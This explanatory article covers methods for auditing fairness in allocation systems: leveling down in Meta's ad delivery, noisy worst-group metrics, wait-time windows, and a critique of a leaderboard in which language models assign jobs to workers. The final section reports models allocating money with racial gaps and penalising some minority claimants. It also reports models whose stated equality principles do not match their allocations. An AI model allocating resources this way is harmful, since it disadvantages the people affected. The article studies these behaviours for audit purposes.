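6. Repeat the checks over short and long time windows. If user 1 gets every item for 500 steps and user 2 gets every item for the next 500, Jain's index is 1 over the whole run but 0.5 in each block of 100 steps.

The score in step 2 must handle randomness the same way the objective does, because a lottery can be fair on average but unfair in every outcome.

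### A smaller gap with less for everyone

Meta's advertising system is a real case of false improvement. After settling with the US Department of Justice in 2022 over discrimination in housing ads, Meta built a system that adjusts bids so that the people who see an ad roughly match the mix of people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair using the system and the other not. In all 18 comparisons by race, the mismatch was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But for the same budget, the ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average. In four of the six pairs for a hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad when the system was used.

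Each ad in a pair ran on a different audience, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference in a single pair. The loss was also avoidable, since when Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget between the groups, the ad reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

The settlement also measures gender balance by counting views rather than distinct viewers, so a system that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gets a perfect score.

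Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, blame such failures partly on papers usually reporting only the gap between groups, which hides a drop in either group's performance. They cite a review of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall, the share of true cases a system catches, by lowering the average recall of every group.

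A useless loss is harder to spot when somebody else gained at the same time. Suppose a screening program catches 60% of cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients, and a "fair" version catches 70% in both groups. If the program can set a separate threshold for each group, it could have caught 70% and 80%, so the 10 points that white patients lost helped nobody. If the clinic had a fixed number of scans to give out, catching more cancers in Black patients would mean catching fewer in white patients. An auditor can tell these two cases apart by undoing the change for one group at a time and checking whether anyone else's result gets worse.

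*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an ad market in which requiring equality caused leveling down. The leveling down stopped when a second constraint kept the total number of ads at its earlier level, so at least one group had to gain.

### The lowest score is partly noise

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups. With 100 test cases per group, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the ten will be about 74% on average. With 1,000 cases per group, the lowest will be about 78% on average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that this gap between the lowest measured accuracy and the true accuracy grows with the number of groups, especially when the groups are small.

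One small group can distort the minimum accuracy. If the system is 80% accurate for every group, and nine groups have 1,000 cases each while the tenth has 20, the system will get 14 or fewer of those 20 right about one time in five, and the audit will report a minimum of 70% or lower.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found such a shortfall in classifiers that return a set of possible answers. The sets were designed to include the right answer 90% of the time in every group, but the measured rate for the worst group averaged 86% to 88%, mainly because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

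Comparing systems by their minimums adds another error, because the best score among many candidates is partly luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared prompts for a language model that flags toxic comments, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. On comments about eight identity groups, the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest group's score by 1.9 points. Chance alone would give the best of 36 equally good prompts an average gain of 2.7 points.

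On comments in six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, initially the lowest, by 6.1 points, but the minimum across languages rose by only 2.4 points because German became the lowest. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend reporting the gain for the group that started with the lowest score alongside the gain in the minimum.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes how to correct a similar problem by picking the worst cases on one half of the data and measuring them on the other half. Applied to groups, this method gives an unbiased estimate for the group it picks. But noise can make it pick the wrong group, so its estimate is on average at or above the true minimum. The ordinary estimate is on average at or below the true minimum, so reporting both gives a useful range.

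### How long someone can go without

An optimizer judged only on long-run averages may score better by making people wait. *Throughput-Optimal Random Access* (2025) explains that on a shared radio channel, total traffic rises the longer one device keeps the channel to itself, while short-term fairness gets worse. *Understanding Fairness and its Impact on Quality of Service in IEEE 802.11* (2008) describes an early study that computed Jain's index in sliding windows and found that wireless networks were fair over long periods but unfair over short ones. Later studies of Wi-Fi disagreed about short-term fairness.

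*Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that each data source gets its promised rate of service in the long run if its accumulated shortfall grows more slowly than time. But the proof sets no limit on the wait between deliveries.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness over the long term from fairness at any time or at regular intervals. The right interval depends on how long people can wait without being harmed, which might be a day for meals and a month for rent. If the window is too short, every policy looks unfair. For example, a system that gives two items per step to ten users always leaves at least eight with nothing in a one-step window. Windows also create zeros at their edges, as they did for requests that arrived just before the hour ended in the eFAIR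 test. Reporting each user's longest wait avoids choosing a window. In the example with two users, the longest wait is 500 steps, compared with one step if they take turns.

### The Social Welfare Function Leaderboard

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 language models distribute work. Each model plays the mayor of a town and assigns jobs to 12 workers, which are smaller language models. Each of the 63 cases has 50 jobs, which are math problems and questions that require combining several facts. The mayor sees every worker's results on standard tests at the start and gets an updated performance record after each job. Workers earn a commission for every job they receive, even if they fail, and the mayor can pass a failed job to another worker.

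Efficiency is the return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of jobs per worker. The score is the product:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{ROI}.$$

If $k$ of the 12 workers share all the jobs equally and the others get none, the fairness factor is $k/12$. So a fairness factor of 0.25 is what you would get if three workers split all the jobs equally.

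| Allocator | Score | 1 − Gini | ROI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: worker with the fewest jobs so far | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: workers with the highest ROI so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (1st of 20 models) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Rule: random worker | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 22.20 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (17th) | 22.20 | 0.438 | 61.27 |
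| GPT-5 High (20th) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

Chat ability was a poor predictor of how the models ranked. On Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, DeepSeek-V3 was 25th and GPT-5 High was 2nd. Two simple rules outscored all the models, and random assignment outscored 15 of them.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian, meaning that their allocations favor productivity over equality. The comparison with the rules casts doubt on this, because two of the models produced inequality without gaining much efficiency. Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model, reached an ROI of 69, which is 57% of what the efficiency rule achieved. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-jobs rule on both factors.

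Shi and colleagues' own data suggest a better explanation, which is that many models relied too heavily on the workers' initial test results. The correlation between those results and the number of jobs a worker got was 0.80 for GPT-5 High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.

One clear advantage of multiplying ROI by the fairness factor is that the ranking doesn't depend on the unit of cost. Shi and colleagues chose a product so that an allocator could not score well by sacrificing one goal for the other. Yet the efficiency rule beat every model despite a fairness factor of 0.25. Doubling the ROI makes up for halving the fairness factor, however unequal the allocation already is, and nothing in the benchmark justifies that tradeoff. The product also hides differences in behavior, since Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tie with very different allocations.

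The formula resembles Sen's welfare measure, the mean times 1 minus the Gini index, but it replaces the mean number of jobs with the ROI, so it is not monotone. Suppose two workers have 4 jobs each and the ROI is 10. If one of them gets 2 more jobs and the ROI stays the same, the score drops from 10 to 9, although neither worker lost any jobs. Sen's measure rises from 4 to 4.5. Halving everyone's jobs at the same ROI would leave the score unchanged. These flaws matter little in the benchmark, where each case has 50 jobs, but they would matter if the total could vary.

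Small differences in rank mean little, because the leaderboard lists no error margins. Claude Sonnet 4 is in fifth place with a score of 27.98, but a table of follow-up tests lists its baseline as 30.22, which would put it first.

In those follow-up tests, Shi and colleagues used prompts to pressure the five best and five worst models. Promising rewards for an equal distribution or threatening penalties for inequality raised the fairness factor by 0.08 on average and lowered the ROI by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value raised the fairness factor by only 0.03 and 0.02.

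Limiting the models to one sentence of reasoning made allocations less equal for eight of the nine models tested, with the Gini index rising from 0.41 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward utilitarian choices, but efficiency, measured by ROI, rose for five models and fell for four.

### Tests from 2026

A model that allocates unequally may still endorse equality when asked. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) had 11 models choose between principles of medical ethics. All of them favored justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the comparisons that included it, and they mostly understood it as equal distribution rather than as priority for those in need. GPT-4.1 chose justice about 69% of the time, but its fairness factor on the leaderboard was 0.48, about as unequal as sharing all the jobs among six of the 12 workers. An audit should therefore record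 what a system gives to whom, since its answers about principles may not predict its allocations.

The test cases should also look like real ones. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models written appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and asked them to divide $10,000. When the appeals in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, the models mostly split the money equally. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the test less obvious, the gap between racial groups grew from $36 to $121. The results also depended on the task, with models favoring minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalizing some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side.

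A language model also cannot replace the people affected when an auditor wants to know whether an allocation seems fair. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and 150 people to judge the same shares of a pirate treasure from one pirate's point of view. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, agreed with the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. The models generally applied stricter standards of fairness than people did.
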